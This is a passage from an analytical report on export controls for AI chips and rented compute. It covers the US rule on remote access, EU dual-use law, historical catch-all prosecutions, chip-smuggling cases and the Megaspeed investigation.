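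The National Law Review argues that BIS has in effect made its prohibition retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. An operator that signed such a contract in 2024 now has to decide whether to report itself for conduct its lawyers may have told it was legal. Reporting usually reduces a penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence against the operator. BIS could avoid most of this unfairness by applying its interpretation only to rentals that continued after November 2026.

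### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to chips that never leave the United States. The National Law Review notes that the EAR define an in-country transfer as taking place within a foreign country, and that the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States. Under the section's text, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H200s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence, but not 800 from the same American provider in Frankfurt.

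Other restrictions still apply in Virginia, including those on support by U.S. persons for weapons programmes and military intelligence. The government can also subpoena an American operator's records or order it to stop serving a customer under sanctions, both of which are much harder in Johor. Officials therefore have a reason to worry less about domestic data centres, but only if they know who is renting. The identity checks that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have provided that information, and the 2026 rule has no equivalent for American data centres.

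The difference could also help American business by bringing Chinese customers to data centres in the United States, though BIS has not given that as a purpose. If the danger is what a Chinese laboratory might do with a trained model, the location of the chips does not matter, because the laboratory can download the weights from a data centre in Virginia as easily as from one in Frankfurt.

### Costs for other countries

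The rule imposes the largest burden on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to send listed chips to these five countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to receive chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can get without one.

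BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the American export control system, and bans on individual companies. Some governments are already acting. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

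Data centres in allied countries can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, but they have to collect information for a foreign government. Katten recommends that they check who ultimately owns each customer, include a ban on resale to D:5 companies in their contracts, and keep the right to audit and suspend customers. Lenders may have to do the same, because a data centre that loses its access to new chips is poor security for a loan. An operator that promised its customers confidentiality will have to renegotiate those contracts or explain to its supplier why it can't answer, which triggers the presumption of knowledge.

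Supporters can reply that the operators chose to build their business on American chips, and that customer checks are normal in banking. The rule also leaves much trade unrestricted. Under § 744.24, a Chinese company can rent up to 757 H100s from a provider without a licence, as long as other Chinese customers don't push the total over the threshold and the company isn't the majority user. The burden on third countries will depend largely on how quickly BIS decides applications, and the rule sets no deadline that operators could plan around.

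### Rented compute in EU law

The EU has no counterpart to § 744.24. Under Article 2 of the dual-use regulation, an export occurs when goods leave the EU's customs territory, or when someone transmits software or technology outside it or makes them available there electronically. If the German distributor keeps its 5,000 accelerators in Frankfurt and lets the Shanghai laboratory log in, no goods leave Germany and the laboratory receives no software or technology from the distributor. Neither Article 3 nor the catch-all in Article 4 therefore applies to the rental.

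When the laboratory downloads the finished model, its weights leave the EU, and an authority could treat this as an export of software or technology. Annex I doesn't list model weights, however, so the export would need a licence only under a catch-all. It would also be debatable whether the exporter was the distributor or the laboratory, which trained the model and controls the file.

Article 8 might apply to some rentals, because the regulation defines technical assistance to include "any other technical service". Engineers in Frankfurt who tuned a cluster of listed chips for warhead simulations would probably be giving technical assistance, and would have to notify the authority if they were aware of the purpose. It is more doubtful that merely renting out the machines would count. In Germany, Article 8 doesn't cover unlisted chips.

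The EU has regulated rented compute more directly through sanctions, which since October 2025 have restricted the sale of high-performance computing and AI services to Russian customers. The restriction depends on who the customer is and has no compute threshold. The EU has no similar restriction for China. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a data centre that only rents out chips, because they fall on developers that place models on the EU market.

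A German company that owns a thousand H100s and wants to rent them to a laboratory in Shanghai needs permission from the US government but not from the German government. If it buys unlisted accelerators and rents those out instead, it normally needs permission from neither. The German government could still restrict either contract under section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, if it learned of the contract in time.

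## How catch-all clauses have been enforced outside AI

The rule on rented compute is too new to have an enforcement record. The older weapons clauses have existed for more than thirty years, but governments mostly publish totals for all export controls, with no separate figure for unlisted goods. Most of what outsiders know about catch-all enforcement comes from court cases.

### European figures

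The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) has the fullest EU data, which cover 2024. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade that year and reported 487 refusals, worth €0.2 billion. They issued 18,549 individual licences, or about 38 for every refusal.

Some of the 487 refusals were catch-all cases, but the total doesn't show how many. The definition of a denial, reproduced in Respectus' *EU*, an online compliance library, covers refusals under Articles 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 of the dual-use regulation, so it combines catch-all refusals with refusals for listed goods, brokering, transit and technical assistance. The European Commission (2026) announcement of the figures attributes all 487 to security risks in the end use, which is also the usual reason for refusing a listed item.

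| What the Commission counts | 2024 | Separate figure for unlisted goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 487 | No |
| Value of individual licences | About €34 billion, including brokering and transfers within the EU | Partly: €3.2 billion for "other/non-listed items" |
| Infringements | 270 (192 in 2023) | No |
| Penalties and fines | 144 (122 in 2023) | No |
| Compliance audits | 1,353 | No |

The €3.2 billion shows that authorities license unlisted goods on a large scale. But the category is mixed, and it counts sales that went ahead, so it doesn't show how many sales a catch-all notice stopped.

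The rise in infringements is equally hard to interpret, because it could reflect more violations, better detection or better reporting. Member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls, an average of about 15 per country.

Governments could publish more without naming any customers. The Commission already publishes separate figures for cyber-surveillance items, including 320 applications, 293 licences and 13 refusals in 2024. Britain's annual reports on strategic exports have included a count of unlisted shipments that customs stopped after officials invoked an end-use control.

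Penalties vary widely between EU countries. Bauer and Bromley (2019), in *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, reported that the longest prison term for an export offence was 30 years in France, 15 in Germany and three in Cyprus, while Slovakia had no prison sentences for such offences. Several member states had little or no experience of investigating or prosecuting export offences. A breach of the EU catch-all is a crime only where national law makes it one.

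### American figures

BIS summarises its cases in a compendium called *Don't Let This Happen to You!* and reports yearly totals for convictions and penalties. It doesn't publish how many cases it brings under each clause of the EAR, but a researcher could count them from the agency's charging letters, which cite the rules that a company allegedly broke.

Most of the cases in the compendium concern listed goods, embargoed countries such as Iran, or buyers on the Entity List. Cases that depend on an end-use clause are much rarer, and two of the clearest, both involving computers, are more than twenty years old.

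In 1998 an IBM subsidiary that sold in Russia pleaded guilty to supplying 17 computers to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The company had reason to believe the laboratory would use them for work on nuclear explosives. The court fined it $8.5 million, the maximum of $500,000 for each of 17 counts. In 2003 the computer maker Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty over machines it had sent in 1996 to Russia's other nuclear weapons design laboratory, and paid a $1 million criminal fine. Knowledge was fairly easy to establish in both cases because the customer's main business was designing nuclear weapons.

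The Entity List lets prosecutors bring cases over ordinary goods. In 2006 the American paint company PPG applied for a licence to supply a protective coating for a nuclear power plant in Pakistan. The coating was on no control list, but the plant belonged to Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, which was on the Entity List, and BIS refused. PPG's Shanghai subsidiary then sent the paint through a Chinese distributor. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2010, and it and PPG together paid $3.75 million. If PPG had accepted the refusal, the public would probably never have heard of the refusal.

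### Aluminium tubes for North Korea

Wetter's 2009 book for SIPRI, *Enforcing European Union Law on Exports of Dual-Use Goods*, reconstructs several European prosecutions from court records and interviews. One concerned Hans-Werner Truppel, who ran a small company near Munich that traded in optical and electronic equipment.

In May 2002 Jun Hozin, a North Korean nuclear expert, ordered 214 tubes of a light, strong aluminium alloy from an exporter named Truppel. The tubes had many commercial uses but also suited the centrifuges that enrich uranium. They were not on the EU's control list, although European and American intelligence services had issued several warnings that North Korea was looking for such tubes. Truppel paid €80,000 for a first batch and declared it at his local customs office, with North Korea as the destination. The customs officer, who had known him for 25 years, cleared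 it without further questions.

A foreign intelligence service then tipped off its German counterpart, and customs told Truppel to wait. BAFA, the German licensing agency, took more than four months to decide whether the catch-all applied. Meanwhile Truppel presented a statement, supplied by Jun, that a Chinese aircraft company would use the tubes. BAFA didn't believe it, and in February 2003 told him that he needed a licence and refused to grant one.

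Truppel paid a Hamburg trading company €5,500 to export the tubes under its own name, using a simplified customs procedure. The ship left on 3 April. Four days later, customs investigators asked where the tubes were and learned they were at sea. The ship was French, and the French government allowed officials to intercept it when it made an unscheduled stop in Egypt.

In May 2004 a court in Stuttgart sentenced Truppel to four years in prison and the trading company's manager to 15 months. BAFA's notice made it easy to prove the first charge, exporting without a required licence. The court also convicted Truppel of attempting to contribute to a nuclear weapon, although according to SIPRI's account the trial couldn't establish that he intended to spread such weapons. He seems to have mainly wanted to recover the money he had already spent.

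The case also led to a change in the law. In 2002, German customs had no power to seize the tubes while BAFA was deciding. Germany created that power in 2007 and used it twice that year.

### O-rings, bearings and steel balls for Pakistan

The Dutch case against Henk Slebos is more useful for judging how much a notice matters, because he sent several kinds of goods to Pakistan and the authorities had handled each differently. Slebos was a university friend of A. Q. Khan, who built Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and secretly supplied other countries. A Dutch court had already convicted Slebos in 1985 over an oscilloscope bound for Pakistan.

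| Goods | On the control list? | Warning to Slebos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pressure gauges | Yes | On the supplier's invoice | Convicted |
| 20 kilograms of triethanolamine, an industrial chemical | Yes | On the supplier's invoice | Convicted |
| 104 graphite blocks | Yes | None recorded | Convicted |
| Several thousand O-rings (seals) | No | Official notice, August 2001 | Convicted |
| Special bearings | No | Two official notices, sent to the wrong address | Acquitted |
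| Several thousand steel balls | No | None | Not charged |

Slebos didn't deny exporting the bearings, which matched the specification for a part of a uranium centrifuge, but the prosecution failed on that count because it couldn't prove that he knew about the notices. The steel balls also matched a centrifuge part, and Dutch officials agreed that the catch-all should have applied to them, but nobody had sent a notice in time. Despite his earlier conviction and his friendship with Khan, prosecutors didn't try to prove that Slebos knew the purpose without being notified.

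Three prosecutors turned down the case against Slebos, which they saw as a minor economic offence because the pressure gauges were worth only €10,000. A fourth accepted it in 2004, after investigators gathered more evidence of the link to Khan. The first court sentenced Slebos to 12 months in prison and fined him €100,000. An appeal court raised this in 2009 to 18 months, six of them suspended, and €135,000.

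Slebos began receiving written warnings in 1983. Until the Netherlands adopted a catch-all in 1997, he could legally ignore them whenever the goods were unlisted.

### Cadence and a listed university

The American company Cadence Design Systems sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since February 2015. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university for years under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center.

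The evidence of knowledge included an email from May 2015. Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias when writing in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Staff in China also concealed the customer's identity from the company's compliance team.

Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties, about three times the value of the sales. The government had to show that Cadence's staff knew who the customer was, but it didn't have to show what the university designed with the tools or that Cadence knew anything about the designs.

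Without the Entity List, the government would have needed evidence of a military or weapons purpose, and a university can always say that its purpose is teaching.

### Why end use is hard to prove

Bauer and Bromley found that cases involving catch-all provisions were rare. One reason is that the important evidence is usually in another country. Prosecutors may have to link the goods to a weapons programme, and the government running that programme won't help them. Countries also organise investigations differently, so a German customs investigator may need help from a police officer in Spain, and formal requests for evidence take time.

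Proving that goods are on a list is much easier than proving what an exporter knew about their end use, as a Swedish case from 1999 illustrates. A pizzeria owner had bought a thyratron, a high-energy switch that can help to set off a nuclear weapon, for a cousin in Tehran, and was trying to send a second. He forged the signatures of three witnesses on a form that named him as the end user. The courts accepted that he might not have known about any military use, but convicted him because the thyratron was a listed item, and sentenced him to four months. Under a catch-all, the same evidence would probably not have been enough to convict him.

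#### Intermediaries and notices

Buyers seldom order under their own names. In *WMD-Related Dual-Use Trade Control Offences in the European Union*, Bauer (2013) pointed to the growing use of intermediaries, front companies and trans-shipment points. With each extra company, the exporter can more plausibly claim that it didn't know the final use.

An official notice removes much of this difficulty but creates smaller ones. Officials have to prove that the exporter received it, that its wording was precise enough, and sometimes that a particular manager read it. A notice also applies only in the member state that issued it, so the exporter may be able to ship from another.

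#### Secret intelligence

Notices often depend on intelligence, which is hard to use in court because a defendant has a right to see the evidence against him. The service that holds the intelligence may want to protect a source, or may have received it from a foreign service on condition that it not be shared.

Countries differ on what intelligence their courts can use as evidence. German courts can hear intercepted telephone calls, but British courts can't. Dutch courts accept intelligence only alongside other evidence. Because two Dutch intelligence officers joined a search in the Slebos case without authorisation, the court couldn't use what the investigators found.

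Governments can also undermine their own prosecutions. In Britain, managers of the machine-tool company Matrix Churchill stood trial over exports to Iraq that could be used to make weapons. The trial collapsed in 1992 after it emerged that the government had relaxed its policy on such exports without telling Parliament and had known that some of the machines had a military purpose. The case led to an official inquiry and, eventually, a new export control law.

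#### The EU standard of awareness

B4Ukraine's *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia* blames the law more than the investigators, arguing that EU law sets a higher knowledge threshold than US law and requires suppliers to check their customers much less. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *EU technology trade sanctions on Russia*, suppliers could have avoided any duty to report or apply for a licence even though public sources described their Russian customers' work for the military. The proposed remedy is a lower standard than "is aware" in Article 4.

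The Slebos case supports this argument, since the awareness rule was already in force when he exported the steel balls. A lower standard would make such cases easier to bring, but it would also expose companies that had misjudged a customer to liability. The EU could reduce that risk by requiring a licence when an exporter suspects a prohibited end use, while reserving criminal penalties for deliberate violations.

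### Checks on the end user

A government can also visit the buyer. BIS reported completing more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time. It handled about 38,000 licence applications that year, or roughly 25 for every check. About a dozen export control officers are posted abroad, each covering a large region. Other American officials and visiting agents do some of the checks.

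An officer can visit the buyer before a shipment to check that it exists and has a use for the goods, or afterwards to check that they arrived. Neither visit proves much about purpose when the goods have many uses, because an inspector who finds a computer at the right address can't tell by looking at it what it has been used to calculate.

The visits also depend on the host government. In China, the commerce ministry arranges them under an understanding reached in 2004, and it allowed none for about two years during the pandemic. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to its Unverified List, which restricts trade with it, and after another 60 days to the Entity List. Checks resumed, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List. The 60-day policy gives a foreign government a reason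 to allow checks, but only on companies it wants to keep trading.

The EU has no inspectors of its own abroad. Its member states rely mainly on signed statements from buyers, and Truppel's statement from China shows that these can be worth very little.

Staff shortages at home also weaken enforcement. BIS has fewer than 200 criminal investigators to enforce all US export controls, though Congress raised the agency's budget from $191 million in 2025 to $235 million in 2026. European customs services put most of their effort into collecting revenue and checking imports, according to Bauer and Bromley. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain have specialised export control units. In countries without one, officers see few cases, so they gain little experience and miss more violations.

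Countries also share enforcement experience poorly. Around the time of Wetter's book, SIPRI observed that no system existed for sharing lessons from prosecuted cases. The EU has since set up a group where national enforcement agencies exchange information, and it met six times in 2024.

### Deterrence and quiet refusals

Defenders of catch-all clauses can argue that prosecutions are the wrong measure of enforcement. Wetter explained that trade across the EU's borders is so large that enforcement has to rely on prevention. Most companies don't want to supply a weapons programme, so they cancel an order when an official warns them about the customer, and the case never reaches the courts or the press. On this view, court records show only the few exporters who ignored a warning.

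The cases offer some support for this. After customs stopped his shipment, Truppel spent months looking for another buyer for the tubes. If he had found one, BAFA's refusal would have ended the matter. The Swedish supplier of the thyratrons refused to sell when the pizzeria owner said he was sending the device to Iran. A week later he called again and falsely claimed to need it for research at a Swedish university, and the supplier sold it to him.

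The clauses did much less to deter people who had already decided to break the rules. Slebos sent the O-rings after an official notice, and PPG's subsidiary sent the paint after a licence refusal. The likely profits were sometimes small. Truppel's lawyer said that the €5,500 Truppel paid the Hamburg company was half of what he expected to earn.

Battlefield evidence gives less support to the deterrence argument. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, counted about 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. At least 80 kinds were subject to American export controls, which suggests that most of the others were ordinary unlisted electronics. The EU had placed Russia under an arms embargo in 2014, so its military catch-all already applied to exporters that knew their goods were for military use. Some of the parts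 may predate the embargo, and many probably passed through distributors. Even so, the clauses left Russian weapons makers with a large supply of cheap components.

Better data could settle more of this dispute. Governments know how many notices they have sent, and could publish how many exporters cancelled the sale, applied for a licence or shipped anyway. EU authorities, which share their refusals with each other, could check foreign customs records to see whether a refusal kept similar goods from the buyer or only moved the sale to another supplier.

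The sixteen member states with a suspicion rule under Article 4 adopted it at different times, which allows another test. Researchers could compare exports to risky destinations of goods just below the control list's thresholds, before and after each state adopted the rule. If the rule deters sales, those exports should fall in the countries that adopted it and not in the others.

Random audits would measure how many violations go undetected, which notices and prosecutions can't. Authorities tend to audit companies they already have reason to examine, so the 1,353 audits of 2024 can't be used to estimate the overall violation rate. Each authority could get a first estimate by choosing a few dozen exporters at random every year and tracing some of their unlisted sales to the final customer.

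## Enforcement against the diversion of AI chips

Enforcement over AI chips has mostly concerned diversion, which means sending goods to a place or customer other than the one named in the export papers. By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, according to a joint Commerce and Justice Department statement reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the best-documented cases the chips were on the control list, so prosecutors didn't have to prove what the buyers wanted them for.

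### Estimates of smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies on public evidence, much of it journalists' accounts of smuggling networks, so it depends on how much of the trade journalists had found. Even the lowest figure would be enough for almost five clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, and the median would be enough for 68.

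In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If they were all B200s, which resold in China for roughly $60,000 each at the time, that would be about 17,000 chips, with the combined TPP of about 38,000 H100s. A full year at that rate would be equivalent to about 150,000 H100s. This is close to the CNAS median, but the two figures cover different years, and CNAS counted chips of all kinds without converting them to H100s.

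Later evidence is less exact. The Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* quotes industry insiders who said that China had built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and its successors), but that these fell far short of what its laboratories need for training. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The analysis doesn't show whether the laboratories rented those chips or used smuggled ones.

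### The criminal cases

The table lists the main American cases with the government's figures. Everything in it is an allegation except the guilty pleas in Texas.

| Case | Announced | Value | What the government announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California (two people) | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges |
| Four people, Florida | November 2025 | $3.9 million in payments from China | Charges |
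| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
| Three people associated with Super Micro, New York | March 2026 | About $2.5 billion | Charges |
| Greg Lui, California | October 2026 | More than $300 million | Arrest and a three-count indictment |

The case involving Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. The defendants include a co-founder of the company but not the company itself, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian intermediary ordered the servers, which passed through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then went on to China. They also accuse the group of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector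 (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). If so, the inspection did harm by giving officials false confidence in the customer.

In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles, of using false paperwork and sending servers through third countries. One count is conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act.

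Listed chips need a licence for export to China, and in all five cases the defendants allegedly had none. False labels and invoices are good evidence that a defendant acted wilfully, and prosecutors do not have to show that a military institute received the chips or that anyone trained a dangerous model on them. In the case against the IBM subsidiary that supplied Arzamas-16, by contrast, prosecutors had to show what the company had reason to believe about the laboratory's work.

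The cases are therefore poor evidence that a knowledge clause could control unlisted chips. Hao Global dealt in H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. For most of that time it could have sent H20s to an ordinary commercial buyer in China without a licence.

In February 2025, Singapore police charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. A minister put the value of the servers at about $390 million. The alleged offence was the false statement about the end user, so the case didn't depend on Singapore controlling the chips. Countries whose export lists are narrower than the American one could use the same approach, but only where the supplier asked for a statement and the buyer lied.

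The joint statement also claims that monetary penalties in US export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, so it would include Cadence's settlement over chip-design software as well as smuggling cases.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

The largest known leak of AI compute to a Chinese company came through a manufacturing order rather than smuggling. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

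*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025) cites government officials who believed that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, gave Reuters a figure of nearly three million. Each die has a TPP of roughly 5,000, about a third of an H100's, so two million would match more than 600,000 H100s by that measure, over four times the CNAS median for a year of smuggling. Huawei's actual gain was smaller because some dies fail during packaging with memory.

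In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transactions.

Two rules should have stopped the shipments. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and a chip at that performance level needed a licence if the customer was based in China. Both rules relied on TSMC finding out who the chips were for or what they could do once packaged, which its customer had reason to hide. TSMC is one of the most capable manufacturers in the world and had a great deal to lose, but it still missed millions of dies. BIS evidently concluded that controls should not depend on a factory detecting such deception, since its November 2024 letter to TSMC and its January 2025 presumption for factories both apply whether or not the factory suspects anyone.

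### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company.

According to the joint statement of 17 November 2026, Commerce started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Huang or the company.

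ChinaTalk says that Megaspeed reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, while CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* (2026) says that Commerce's inquiry stopped suddenly in late 2025 after an email from Nvidia's chief lawyer, and that Megaspeed is now on the US trade blacklist, apparently the Entity List. That listing would restrict exports to Megaspeed, which an exporter's suspicions had not done.

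In early December, the Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reported that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in both the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations. Its sources said that such inquiries can end without charges. CNN's sources, however, expected charges soon against more people tied to Megaspeed, according to RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026).

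It is still unclear which rule anyone broke. If someone moved Megaspeed's chips into China, the case would be like the five in the table. If the chips stayed in Malaysia, a prosecutor would have to show that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, and so covered by the October 2023 clause, or rely on BIS's disputed claim about majority use.

Nvidia's liability would depend on what it knew. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. That answers an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, but the EAR's definition of knowledge covers more than belief.

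In April 2026, ten months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia applied for a licence to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* traces that company's past ownership partly to an investment firm controlled by Alice Huang's sister. Nvidia says that all its shipments were legal and authorised by the government. Its application also disclosed the proposed buyer to BIS, as exporters are supposed to do.

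### How much the rule on rented compute could stop

The rule on rented compute, § 744.24, addresses a larger source of compute than smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplies about a fifth of all China's compute and a third of the compute in clusters big enough for frontier training, equal to about 1.2 million H100s. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

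ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of delay. If Chinese companies would reach a certain level of compute in March without the rule but in June with it, the delay is three months. The model counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including chips rented abroad. Each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented compute would mean a delay of five or six months.

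If China lost the whole rented third of its compute, the remaining two-thirds would have to grow by half to make up the loss. By a rough calculation, that would take seven months if the stock doubled every year, and ten and a half if it doubled every 18 months. ChinaTalk's figure implies a delay of more than ten months if the rule were fully effective. The figure therefore seems to depend on fairly slow growth in China's other sources of compute, or on a rented share that would otherwise have risen above a third. Faster growth in Chinese chip production would shorten the delay.

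ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. The largest unknown, which accounts for about half the spread in the results, is how much rented compute the rule will reach. That depends on the rule's legal scope, the share of licences that BIS approves, and leakage. The model also leaves out the rule's tighter conditions for chip factories. It measures only compute, but a Chinese laboratory can also narrow the capability gap by copying published methods, training on the outputs of American models, or using stolen weights.

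In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's total compute, but by November a new model had lowered the estimate to a fifth. Much of the difference may come from the change in method.

#### Other estimates

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written around May 2026, starts from American chip sales and disclosures totalling about 20 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out capacity leaves 16 million, and then subtracting the capacity used by American frontier laboratories leaves about 11 million. Chinese customers could be renting from this pool, but most of it serves other people, so the figure is only an upper bound. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million is about a ninth of the 11 million.

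The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described more than $21 billion of investment in AI data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. SemiAnalysis had expected China's largest cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly four gigawatts.

Its research director, Daniel Nishball, told the Hindustan Times that the new rule "will close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation was more guarded in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, saying that the result would depend on enforcement. Nishball was judging what the rule covers, and ChinaTalk agrees with him on that. The disagreement is about how much will get past it.

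Some customers lost capacity before BIS enforced anything. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. Banks are reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. A lender can withdraw without proof of a violation, so the rule may affect some contracts that BIS would never have examined.

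### What could weaken the rule

#### Intermediaries

Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that Chinese AI companies were already looking at data centres in the United States and Europe, through local companies with no obvious ties to China. They thought this would be risky and that it would be hard to find clusters large enough to train new models.

BIS's licensing files show how difficult it is to judge an unfamiliar company. Many of Nvidia's applications to sell chips to China named Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix as companies that might install the systems. Each application stated that the risk of diversion was low, but New York Times reporters visited the two companies' offices in China and found them empty.

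#### The exception for recommender systems

DayOne runs the two largest data centre sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that has a leading short-video platform and that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The exception covers ranking videos. Chris McGuire, an export control specialist, said on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading would make the exception "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

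If BIS accepted that 40 per cent of all rented compute was for recommenders, the delay in ChinaTalk's model would shrink by more than four months. BIS can insist on a strict reading of the exception, but to check whether a workload qualifies, it would need evidence from an operator whose largest customer wants the exception.

#### Slow licensing

ChinaTalk reports that BIS now takes far longer to process licences than it did a few years ago. Slow licensing can itself keep chips from Chinese companies. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without action. Approval would have added almost as much compute as China's entire pool of rented compute. The H200s were listed chips for Chinese-headquartered companies, so they had required a licence since October 2023, independently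 of the new rule.

Delay, however, affects a Malaysian hospital's supplier much as it affects ByteDance's, and honest companies waiting months for an answer will press for exemptions or buy from someone else. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause chip shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, although phone chips were presumably not the rule's main target.

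#### Political pressure on the agency

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) showed that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, so the agency did not approve everything Nvidia requested.

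Chips approved for export don't always reach their buyers. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, but its interim chief executive later told investors that the company had halted all those shipments, including licensed ones.

The government has mixed motives because it takes 25 per cent of the revenue from these sales under the January 2026 policy. The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance's unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had commented through Nvidia on the draft conditions for the sales. Agencies often consult the companies they regulate, but here the consultation included the buyers whom the conditions were meant to restrain.

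Lawmakers have also asked BIS head Jeffrey Kessler whether Nvidia intervened in a smuggling investigation, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Commerce says it follows national security rules closely. ChinaTalk has more doubts about the will to enforce the rule than about the rule itself. It says that a week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned over his relationship with Megaspeed's founder.

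#### Host countries

American agents can't search a data centre in Johor or Batam without local help. Singapore's police helped at Megaspeed in June 2025, but host governments want the investment and may see no reason to police a contract that their own law permits. Fedasiuk also suggested that Brazil had attracted attention partly because it has looser rules on disclosing who runs a company, and that other markets outside the five named countries might need the same treatment.

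Companies, as well as foreign governments, can cooperate poorly with investigations. In November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro, an American company, had given its inquiry only limited help. Super Micro said it had been responsive.

### Records, reports and penalties

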